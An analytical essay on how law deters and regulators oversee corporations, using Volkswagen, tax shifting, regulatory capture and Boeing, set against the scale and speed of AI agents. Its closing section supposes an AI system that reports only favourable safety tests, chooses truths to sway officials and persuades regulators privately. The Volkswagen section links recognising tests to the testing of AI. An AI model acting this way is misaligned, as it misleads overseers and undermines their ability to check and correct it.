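Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which is about 13 million tokens, or perhaps 10 million words, per agent. A typist at 40 words a minute would need nearly six months without a break to type what the average agent wrote in under four days. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, only about three per agent per hour, so they spent most of their effort on their own work.

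The whole effort was cheap by corporate standards. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of an earlier model, which puts the share for Navier–Stokes at about $6.5 million.

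Credit is disputed. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, two mathematicians who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute does not affect what the agents show about speed and scale. No company could hire 10,000 expert mathematicians, move them to a different problem and have a proof in less than a week.

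The result is harder to call superhuman in quality. The agents succeeded where human experts had failed for decades, but they put in centuries' worth of effort, and people chose the problem and decided where to send the agents. In mathematics, at least, the distinction may be losing its practical importance.

AI teams share some of the weaknesses of human organisations. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with about fourfold in teams where a coordinating agent checked the work. *Scaling Behavior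 of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that teams did worse on a set of philosophy questions, with one agent getting 94% right, four agents 61% and eight agents 75%.

So adding agents can go wrong in much the same way as adding staff. But the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to split a fixed budget, whereas OpenAI could spend millions of dollars. A developer can also switch its agents to a better model partway through a project, and an employer has no equivalent for its staff. OpenAI did this during the Navier–Stokes effort when a better version of its model became available.

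### Which kind of superiority the precedent covers

According to Kolt, AI agents may bring "speed, scale, and smarts". Institutions have had plenty of practice with the scale of corporations and states, including the money, territory and followers that come with it. That experience is relevant to an AI agent whose main advantage is that it has many copies or a large budget, but much less relevant to speed. The sausage-casing case in Scotland lasted about 400 times as long as OpenAI's effort. As for smarts, courts and regulators have never had to judge an opponent whose plans the smartest people could not understand even with all the documents.

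Regulators can use AI too. Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of their day, and such people might keep up with an agent that far outperforms an unaided inspector. But the check would then depend on whether those tools are good and trustworthy enough, which we cannot learn from the history of corporations and states.

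## How far law deters corporations, and how they evade it

Courts and regulators restrain corporations mainly by threatening to take their money. A firm that cares only about profit will break a rule whenever

gain > chance of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose a firm can make $100 million by skipping a required safety measure, with a one-in-three chance of getting caught. A $100 million fine would cancel the gain if the firm were caught, but the expected fine is only about $33 million, so skipping the measure is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $300 million to make obeying the rule more profitable. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, it would have to exceed $1 billion.

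The formula leaves out that a convicted firm can lose customers and licences as well as paying the fine, and that managers may misjudge the odds or obey the law because they think they should. But it explains why a fine that looks harsh in a single case can still be too low, since the fine also has to make up for the breaches that nobody found.

### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose the same firm owns only $150 million. A judge can set a fine of $301 million or $3 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it has. Its expected loss is at most a third of $150 million, or $50 million, which is half of what it stands to gain. Even if the court can also seize the $100 million gain, the expected loss rises only to about $83 million. No fine can deter this firm unless its chance of getting caught is at least 40%.

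Lawyers call a party that can't pay what it owes "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses a mathematical model of accidents to show that a party takes too little care when its assets fall too far short of the harm it might cause, because others will bear part of the loss whatever the court decides. Large firms can have this problem too, because they own more but can also cause bigger accidents. Some firms deliberately make it worse by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little or by buying risky parts from small suppliers.

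One remedy is to let firms into a dangerous business only if they own enough to pay for the damage they might cause. Another is to make them buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds drawbacks in both. A minimum-asset rule can shut out small firms that ought to be in the business. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, insurance makes the firm more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents.

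Neither remedy works for the largest harms. No company or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so every company is judgment proof in such a catastrophe.

### How much fraud nobody finds

The one-in-three chance in the example is close to a real estimate. The chance is hard to estimate because nobody can count undiscovered frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) addressed this problem by using the collapse of an accounting firm.

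Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, all of which had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to search the books they inherited, as did journalists and investors looking for similar scandals. Andersen's former clients therefore came under much closer scrutiny than other companies, and they had no warning of this when they decided whether to cheat.

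The study compares 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One of its measures is whether a company had to correct its accounts for reasons other than clerical error. The study's figures imply that about 14% of Andersen's former clients did, compared with about 5% of the others. If both groups cheated equally often and the extra scrutiny exposed all the cheating, ordinary scrutiny catches about 5 in 14 cases.

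Both assumptions could be wrong. Andersen's clients may have been more dishonest than other companies, although they looked no worse in the years before the scandal, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant in 2004–2006. The second assumption almost certainly overstates how much fraud was detected at the former clients, since some must have stayed hidden even there. This error makes ordinary detection look better than it is.

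Across four measures of misconduct, the estimated chance of detection runs from 29% to 52%. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud (misleading investors) that later came to light. If only a third of such fraud is detected, this implies that roughly 10% of large companies commit it in any year, detected or not. Dyck and colleagues put the cost at 1.6% of the companies' share value each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

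These numbers call for some caution. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits before a verdict, and one of the four measures rests on only 21 cases. The data are also more than twenty years old and cover listed companies, whose accounts many people have a professional reason to read. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that even at these companies, detection depends heavily on employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on the people paid to check the accounts. Pollution and unsafe products may be easier or harder to hide than false accounts, so the numbers may not apply to them.

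### Cars that recognised the test

A company can evade a law by secretly breaking it, as the German carmaker Volkswagen did, or by finding a legal way around it.

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs, a car may emit. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a standard driving pattern. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that could detect this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software switched the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. US prosecutors alleged that an Audi manager ordered the cheating when his team found it could not meet the limits within the design constraints that other departments had set.

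The tests that exposed the scheme were meant to prove to European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in America, and they tested three in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013. Some of the cars emitted far more on the road than American standards allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

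The team delivered its final report in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not confess. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) describes how the company updated the cheating software that year, partly to reduce stress on the emissions equipment, which probably meant running it less. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. California's air regulator meanwhile ran its own tests, confirmed the gap and noticed that the car's computer was sending unexpected signals to the engine. Its staff put these findings to Volkswagen in a series of meetings until, as one of them told Good Morning America, the company "ran out of excuses or lies". Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015, more than two years after the road tests.

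Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days of the public announcement of its emissions cheating, and the company had to recall 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion for about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, a total of roughly $7,300 a car. Including buybacks, repairs and compensation, the worldwide cost eventually exceeded €30 billion.

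So the penalty was big enough, and Volkswagen, unlike the firm with $150 million, could pay it. If the company had expected to lose €30 billion, a gain of €3 billion would have justified cheating only if the chance of getting caught was below 10%. Deterrence failed because the managers presumably thought it was. For years they were right, because regulators kept running a test that the cars could recognise. A test is informative only if the thing being tested can't tell it from ordinary use, which is now a problem for people who test AI systems too.

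### Moving profits without breaking the law

Companies that avoid tax often don't need to hide it. Suppose a company makes a $100 million profit each year selling phones in a country that taxes profits at 25%, so it owes $25 million. It then moves its patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven with a 5% rate, and the branch that sells the phones pays this subsidiary $80 million a year to use them. The company now owes $5 million in the first country and $4 million in the haven, so it has cut its tax bill to $9 million without changing its phones, customers or engineers.

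Subsidiaries can also shift profits by lending each other money or by trading goods at prices chosen to reduce tax. The main defence is the arm's-length principle, which requires them to charge each other what they would charge an unrelated company. But unrelated companies rarely rent something like a famous company's logo, so there is often no market price for comparison. Some of these payments probably break the rule, but overstretched tax offices struggle to prove it, and the line between lawful tax avoidance and illegal evasion is blurred in practice.

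*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates how much profit multinationals shift into tax havens by comparing foreign-owned firms with local ones. In most countries, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local firms, but in tax havens they are far more profitable. Foreign firms in Ireland reported $8 of profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents. Differences in worker productivity can't explain a sixteenfold gap, so most of the difference must be profit that companies earned elsewhere. After allowing for real differences between firms, such as how much machinery and research they have, the paper estimates that multinationals shifted $616 billion into havens in 2015, or 36% of all the profits they made outside their home countries. A separate method, which tracks suspiciously large payments into havens,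 gave a similar total.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, criticised an early version of this study for confusing tax competition between developed countries with tax evasion. It compared the mistake to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who hide their income in the Cayman Islands. The criticism is fair about legality, since most of the $616 billion did not involve a proven crime. But the comparison with Florida is weak, because those New Yorkers have to live there, while the study is meant to count only profits that companies moved without moving the work.

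Governments have been trying to stop companies from shifting profits to tax havens since 2015, with some success. Gidron, Wier and Zucman find in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that the share of foreign profits shifted to havens rose from 4% in 1975 to a peak around 2018, then fell to 34% by 2023. If the trend before 2015 had continued, the share would have passed 40%. Companies still shifted a record $1,038 billion in 2023 because their foreign profits had grown so much.

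American companies account for the whole decline in profit shifting. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023, while the share for companies from other countries rose from 27% to 31%. The decline began with a law that introduced new measures against profit shifting but also cut the American corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, so the lower rate may explain some of the improvement. Stricter enforcement of the arm's-length principle seems to have accomplished little, and Gidron and colleagues cite research suggesting that it mainly created more work for tax advisers.

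### The global minimum tax in 2026

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories took a different approach and agreed to make havens less rewarding. Multinationals with revenue above €750 million would pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The company in the phone example pays 5% on the $80 million in the haven, so it would owe another 10%, or $8 million. Its total bill would rise from $9 million to about $17 million, and shifting profits would still save it half as much as before.

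The design gives havens a reason to cooperate. A haven can collect the extra tax itself. If it doesn't, the country where the company is headquartered can, and if that country won't, other countries where the company operates can. A haven that refuses to raise its rate therefore loses the revenue to another country without lowering the company's tax bill.

Many countries began applying the tax in 2024. But in January 2025 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, and his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the extra tax to American companies. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, reached a political deal on the dispute in June 2025. In January 2026 the OECD (2026), the intergovernmental organisation that runs the negotiations, announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed on a "side by side" arrangement. It exempts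 American-headquartered companies from the two backup rules, which let the headquarters country or other countries collect what a haven does not. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the official reason is that American law already taxes these companies' profits robustly enough. Havens can still charge them the extra tax, and other countries got a renewed commitment to that part of the system in return, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*.

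One campaigner, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, said the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. The exemption weakens the design because if a haven decides not to collect the extra tax from an American company, only the United States can now step in, under its own rules. Havens may be tempted to compete for American companies again.

For now, Bermuda and Ireland are collecting a lot of money from their new corporate taxes. Bermuda had no corporate income tax before 2025, and Solomon reports in *Burt* (2026) that its new one has already raised more than $1 billion. Ireland expects €5 billion from the 15% rate in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The extra tax also helped push Irish corporate tax receipts to a record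 €10.8 billion in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

The companies are paying more tax, which was one of the aims. But much of the money is going to the havens, and the countries that lost the profits had hoped to get them back. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether havens will now compete through tax incentives instead of low rates. Bermuda, for example, could return some of its new revenue to the companies as subsidies.

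### A rule that companies mostly obeyed

American power plants show how well deterrence can work when detection is nearly certain. In 1990 they emitted almost 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. That year Congress capped the total and required plants to hold a permit for every ton they emitted. Plants could buy permits from one another. Instruments in the chimneys measured the gas continuously. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed owed an automatic penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton and had to make up the missing permits the following year.

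For much of the 1990s a permit cost between $100 and $200. A plant that skipped a $150 permit risked a $2,000 penalty, so cheating could save money only if the chance of getting caught was below about one in thirteen. An instrument in the chimney made that chance far higher. Almost all companies complied. By 2020 emissions had fallen below one million tons, although later rules and cheap natural gas, which displaced coal, caused part of the drop.

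Volkswagen's regulators had tested a car briefly in a laboratory, under conditions the company knew in advance. The instruments in the chimneys measured everything the plant emitted in normal operation, so there was no separate test for its operator to recognise. Such monitoring suits a few thousand large chimneys and a gas that is easy to measure. It would be much harder to monitor a company's accounts this way, or the reasons for the price one subsidiary charges another.

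### Making managers pay

The people who decide whether a corporation breaks the law have different interests from the company. Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own little of a company's stock may commit fraud even when the company can expect to lose by it. A manager may collect a bonus this year for sales that lead to a fine ten years later, when he has left and the shareholders have to pay.

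A manager can't pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders, and the threat of prison remains even if the company has no money left. Fines and damages are easier to pass on, because companies buy insurance for their directors and officers. This insurance does not cover convicted executives, which, according to Dyck and colleagues, is why defendants in securities fraud cases settle before a verdict.

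After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and those who wilfully certify false ones face up to 20 years in prison. In Dyck and colleagues' figures, the share of large companies committing securities fraud that later came to light fell from 4.8% in 2000–2001 to 2.3% in 2004–2005. This is consistent with personal liability deterring managers, but the law may have caused only part of the fall, because companies start more frauds in booms and the stock market boom had ended by then. Even so, Dyck and colleagues calculate that the law, which cost companies about $20 billion a year to comply with, would pay for itself if it stopped one large company in a hundred from starting a fraud.

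The Volkswagen case shows how hard it is to punish the people responsible. The Justice Department charged six executives and employees when the company agreed to plead guilty. An engineer, James Liang, had already pleaded guilty to his part in the conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. The same judge later sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager the FBI had arrested in Florida, to seven years. Most of the others stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke, a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced two of them to prison.

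In the United States, the threat of prosecution has since weakened in some areas. In February 2025 Trump ordered a 180-day halt to new Justice Department investigations under the law that forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. The department resumed in June with narrower priorities. It also agreed that year to drop a criminal charge against the aircraft maker Boeing in return for payments and other commitments.

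In May 2025 the US Justice Department's Criminal Division clarified its offer to companies. It will not prosecute those that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate fully and repair the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. This could strengthen detection, the weakest part of deterrence, by exposing crimes that investigators would never have found. But the offer appeals mainly to companies that expect to get caught. A company that thinks its chance of discovery is one in three may prefer to keep quiet, especially if it has little fear of prosecution.

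## Regulatory capture

The deterrence formula holds only if the people who look for breaches want to find them. But the industry they watch usually has more money and engineers than they do, and cares more about the outcome than almost anyone else. A company that uses these advantages to capture its regulator doesn't need to hide anything, because the rule, or the way officials apply it, has changed in its favour.

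### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards what the regulated industry wants. This can happen in the wording of the law or in how officials apply it, and it has to happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

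1. Say what the public interest required, precisely enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry tried to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly explain a good part of the change.

Suppose an agency raises the limit on a chemical that factories discharge into rivers. If the manufacturers proved, with data anyone can check, that the old limit protected nobody, they persuaded the agency honestly and the public lost nothing. If an official misplaced a decimal point, the public lost and the manufacturers gained, but the manufacturers didn't cause the error, so this is incompetence. A bribe can be a means of capture if it buys the new limit. But if it only gets one factory a permit it should not have, it is ordinary corruption and leaves the policy unchanged.

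Contact between officials and industry does not prove capture. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties can give an agency better information, improve compliance and prevent rules from having harmful side effects. For example, an agency that refused to talk to chemical companies would probably write worse rules about chemicals.

One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for regulatory capture is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new commission that regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what an interested observer predicted, not what the commission did.

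Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits worth $100 million a year and costs $40 million, so the public gains $60 million. If the industry weakens the rule and cuts the benefits by $20 million, the public still gains $40 million. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*. Under *strong capture*, the industry's influence might cut the benefits by $70 million, so the public loses $10 million and would be better off with no rule, or with a new rule and a new agency.

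### Why a small industry can defeat a large public

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that this happens because the gains from a favourable rule go to a few companies, while the costs fall on millions of people.

Stigler's main example was a limit on oil imports, which raised the price of petroleum products and cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans at the time. He estimated that the limit was worth about $2.5 billion to the industry. If a hundred companies had shared this equally, each would have gained $25 million a year. A company with that much at stake can hire lawyers, pay for studies and support friendly politicians. A citizen who spent a day learning about oil quotas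 would probably lose more in wages than the quotas cost them.

Politicians face the same problem. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten have good reason to fund a rival, but few voters will notice what the refusals saved them.

Stigler also explained that the oil industry preferred an expensive quota to a cheaper cash subsidy because the cash would have attracted new refiners seeking a share. He expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out competitors, and noted that the agency regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

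The theory explains a lot, but it can't be a general rule. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and Stigler's own statistics were mixed. He expected large occupations, and those concentrated in cities, to obtain licensing laws earlier, because such laws keep out competitors. More than half of his estimates for individual occupations were not statistically significant. The theory also doesn't easily explain the many pollution and safety rules that industries opposed but failed to stop.

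Those rules have changed what industries want from regulators. According to Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to acquire it. They call such weakening *corrosive capture*. Many of Stigler's followers favoured abolishing regulation as a remedy, but that looks much less attractive when abolition may be what the industry wants.

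### Information, jobs and outlook

A regulator often has to ask the industry how its products work. Moss and Carpenter describe an analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which shows that in a very complex field such as finance, even a completely public-spirited agency may end up with rules that favour industry because it can't write workable ones without the industry's help. Banning the activity or leaving it unregulated may be worse for the public. An observer who sees only the lenient rule can't tell whether the agency gave in to the industry or did the best it could.

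Jobs also tie officials to companies. Officials may be lenient with companies that could hire them later, and companies hire former officials to influence the ones who remain. The movement of people between government and industry is called the *revolving door*. Lobbyists often say that clients pay former officials for their expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tested this by measuring how the income of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator changed after the senator left office. A lobbyist whose senator has just retired still knows as much about subjects such as health policy but has lost a friend in power.

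"Revolving Door Lobbyists" compared former congressional staff whose old employers had left Congress with others whose old employers had stayed, allowing for changes in the fortunes of each party and chamber. Revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist, within six months of the departure and did not recover. The drop was large when the departing senator had sat on one of the committees that control taxes and spending, and close to zero when the politician had no such seat. So clients were paying a good deal for connections. But the study measures access to Congress, not to regulatory agencies, and it does not show that the access changed any law.

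Threats can also influence regulators, since an agency that wants to be strict may hold back because a company could sue it or complain to the politicians who set its budget. Some officials favor an industry without any threat or reward. After years of meetings with bankers, a bank regulator may come to see the world as bankers do and sincerely believe that what is good for banks is good for the country. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but still require proof that the industry set out to shape the regulator's views and that the public suffered for it. Such proof is hard to find, because lunches and conferences leave little evidence of what the industry intended.

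### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had added software called MCAS to help compensate for them. According to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026), faulty readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly in both crashes, and the pilots could not regain control.

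The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the checking. The FAA describes Boeing's certification unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency, but the unit's members are employed and paid by Boeing. Delegation spares the FAA from hiring thousands more engineers, many of whom would have to learn about the aircraft from Boeing anyway.

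The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. It also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, whereas federal guidelines assume four. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found several cases in which Boeing employees representing the FAA failed to pass on safety information. In some, an employee had raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the agency.

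The FAA's handling of MCAS may not have been regulatory capture, because Boeing deceived the agency. Policy did depart from the public interest, since pilots should know about software that can point their aircraft at the ground, and the FAA's training requirements did not call for that knowledge. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. If FAA officials had known the truth, they might well have demanded more training.

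Other findings in the House report come closer to capture. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected to the experts' conclusions, including in a dispute about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. The agency had also relied so heavily on the manufacturer's employees for its knowledge of new aircraft that two of them could mislead it about a critical system. So the case seems to combine a fraud with a longer history of deference that made the fraud easier. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the capture was weak despite the 346 deaths, because "weak" describes the net effect of the whole system, and flying is still far safer with the FAA than it would be without any certification.

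The prosecution shows how much can go wrong after a breach comes to light. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out the history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agree to drop the charge if it meets certain conditions |
| May 2024 | Prosecutors tell the court that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud |
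| May 2025 | Prosecutors agree not to pursue the case if Boeing pays $1.1 billion and makes improvements |
| November 2025 | A judge dismisses the charge at the prosecutors' request |
| March 2026 | The appeals court rejects the families' challenges |

Between the second and third events, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge did not approve the deal, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department later defended dropping the case by saying that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. The risk was real, since a jury in 2022 had acquitted the only Boeing employee charged over the MAX.

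Relatives of the victims had asked the courts to set the 2021 agreement aside because prosecutors negotiated it without telling them. In 2023 the appeals court said their challenge was premature. In 2026 it said the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy that the court had treated the same claim as first too early and then too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). The court also held that it had no power to decide whether dropping the charge served the public interest. The families asked the full court to reconsider in April 2026 (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

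An independent court existed, but it never tried Boeing because the decision to prosecute belonged to the government. This doesn't prove that Boeing captured the Justice Department, since prosecutors also settle cases against weak companies. Civil courts have been a more reliable check. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

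After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue these certificates again on alternating weeks, and in July 2026 it announced that it would restore the power fully. As Airways explains, the certificates cover individual aircraft, not the design, so Boeing has not regained the power to approve another MCAS by itself. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production. For that to work, inspectors must be able to recognise risks that Boeing has not pointed out.

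### Over-diagnosis, and agencies that resist

Moss and Carpenter think people see capture far too often. Every regulation helps somebody, so a critic can always find a beneficiary and accuse it of having arranged the rule. In 1927, American regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasting, which scholars later treated as a classic case of established stations keeping out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the records and found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

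Agencies differ in how well they resist capture. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American agencies that deal with public health, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. He found the health agencies considerably more independent of the industries they oversee. They had built their own scientific expertise, which gave them authority with the public, and they had allies outside the industry.

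In 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist at the agency, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company repeatedly contacted her and her superiors. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. Kelsey could resist this pressure because she understood the science well enough to see what was missing from the application, and because the law let her withhold approval until she was satisfied.

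Other defences reduce an agency's dependence on a single source of advice. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so state officials and consumer groups can answer the industry. Courts can strike down decisions made without good reasons. Newspapers can embarrass an agency that quietly favours the industry, and mine-safety regulators have been more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. But a defence that works in one field can backfire in another. Splitting oversight of an industry among several agencies makes it harder to capture them all, but in a field as complicated as finance it may leave each agency with too few experts.

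Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard of proof may miss some real capture. The standard suits a scholar deciding whether to accuse an agency better than it suits someone designing one, since successful capture is likely to leave little evidence of intent, and a law against officials accepting jobs from regulated companies does much less harm than a disaster. The evidence that agencies can resist capture is also mostly American and mostly from agencies whose staff could understand the products they regulated.

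### AI companies and the rules for AI

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried most about capture that would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. These counts don't measure how well each method works.

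AI companies and their investors have spent increasing amounts on lobbying and elections. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. It opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, especially by individual states. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules.

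The industry had mixed results in the legislatures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

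Many technology companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar method from the 2000s, when federal banking agencies used national rules to override state mortgage laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

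This record shows much influence, but it does not prove capture. People disagree in good faith about what the public interest requires of AI law, and some critics of the vetoed California bill had no industry ties. Much of the spending also goes toward influencing legislators rather than regulators, which makes it a question of state capture. The companies also disagree with one another. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation in order to capture it, much as Stigler would have predicted of a company that wants to burden smaller competitors. The California law that Anthropic endorsed fits this accusation poorly, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The smaller fines in New York are easier to read as corrosion, although legislators also weaken bills for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

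### A more persuasive industry

An AI agent, or a company with better AI than its regulator, would be strongest where regulators are already weak. Officials sometimes need to notice what is missing from an application, as Kelsey did. Suppose a developer has run twelve safety tests and its AI system writes a report on only the ten that went well. Everything in the report could be true, and an official who can't think of the other two tests couldn't tell it from honest persuasion. A system that understands the official better can also choose more effectively which truths to present.

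The agency would also be more tempted to delegate. If only another AI system can evaluate an AI system quickly enough, the agency may have to use one from the developer, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. Those engineers could explain afterwards why they had kept quiet, but an AI evaluator might not be able to do so reliably.

Persuasion by AI agents could also replace slower methods of capture. An industry now needs years of dinners, conferences and job offers to win a few hundred officials over to its outlook. An AI agent could talk to each of them every day, patiently and in private, and adapt its arguments to what that person finds convincing. Rules on gifts and later employment would not cover this, because it involves neither.

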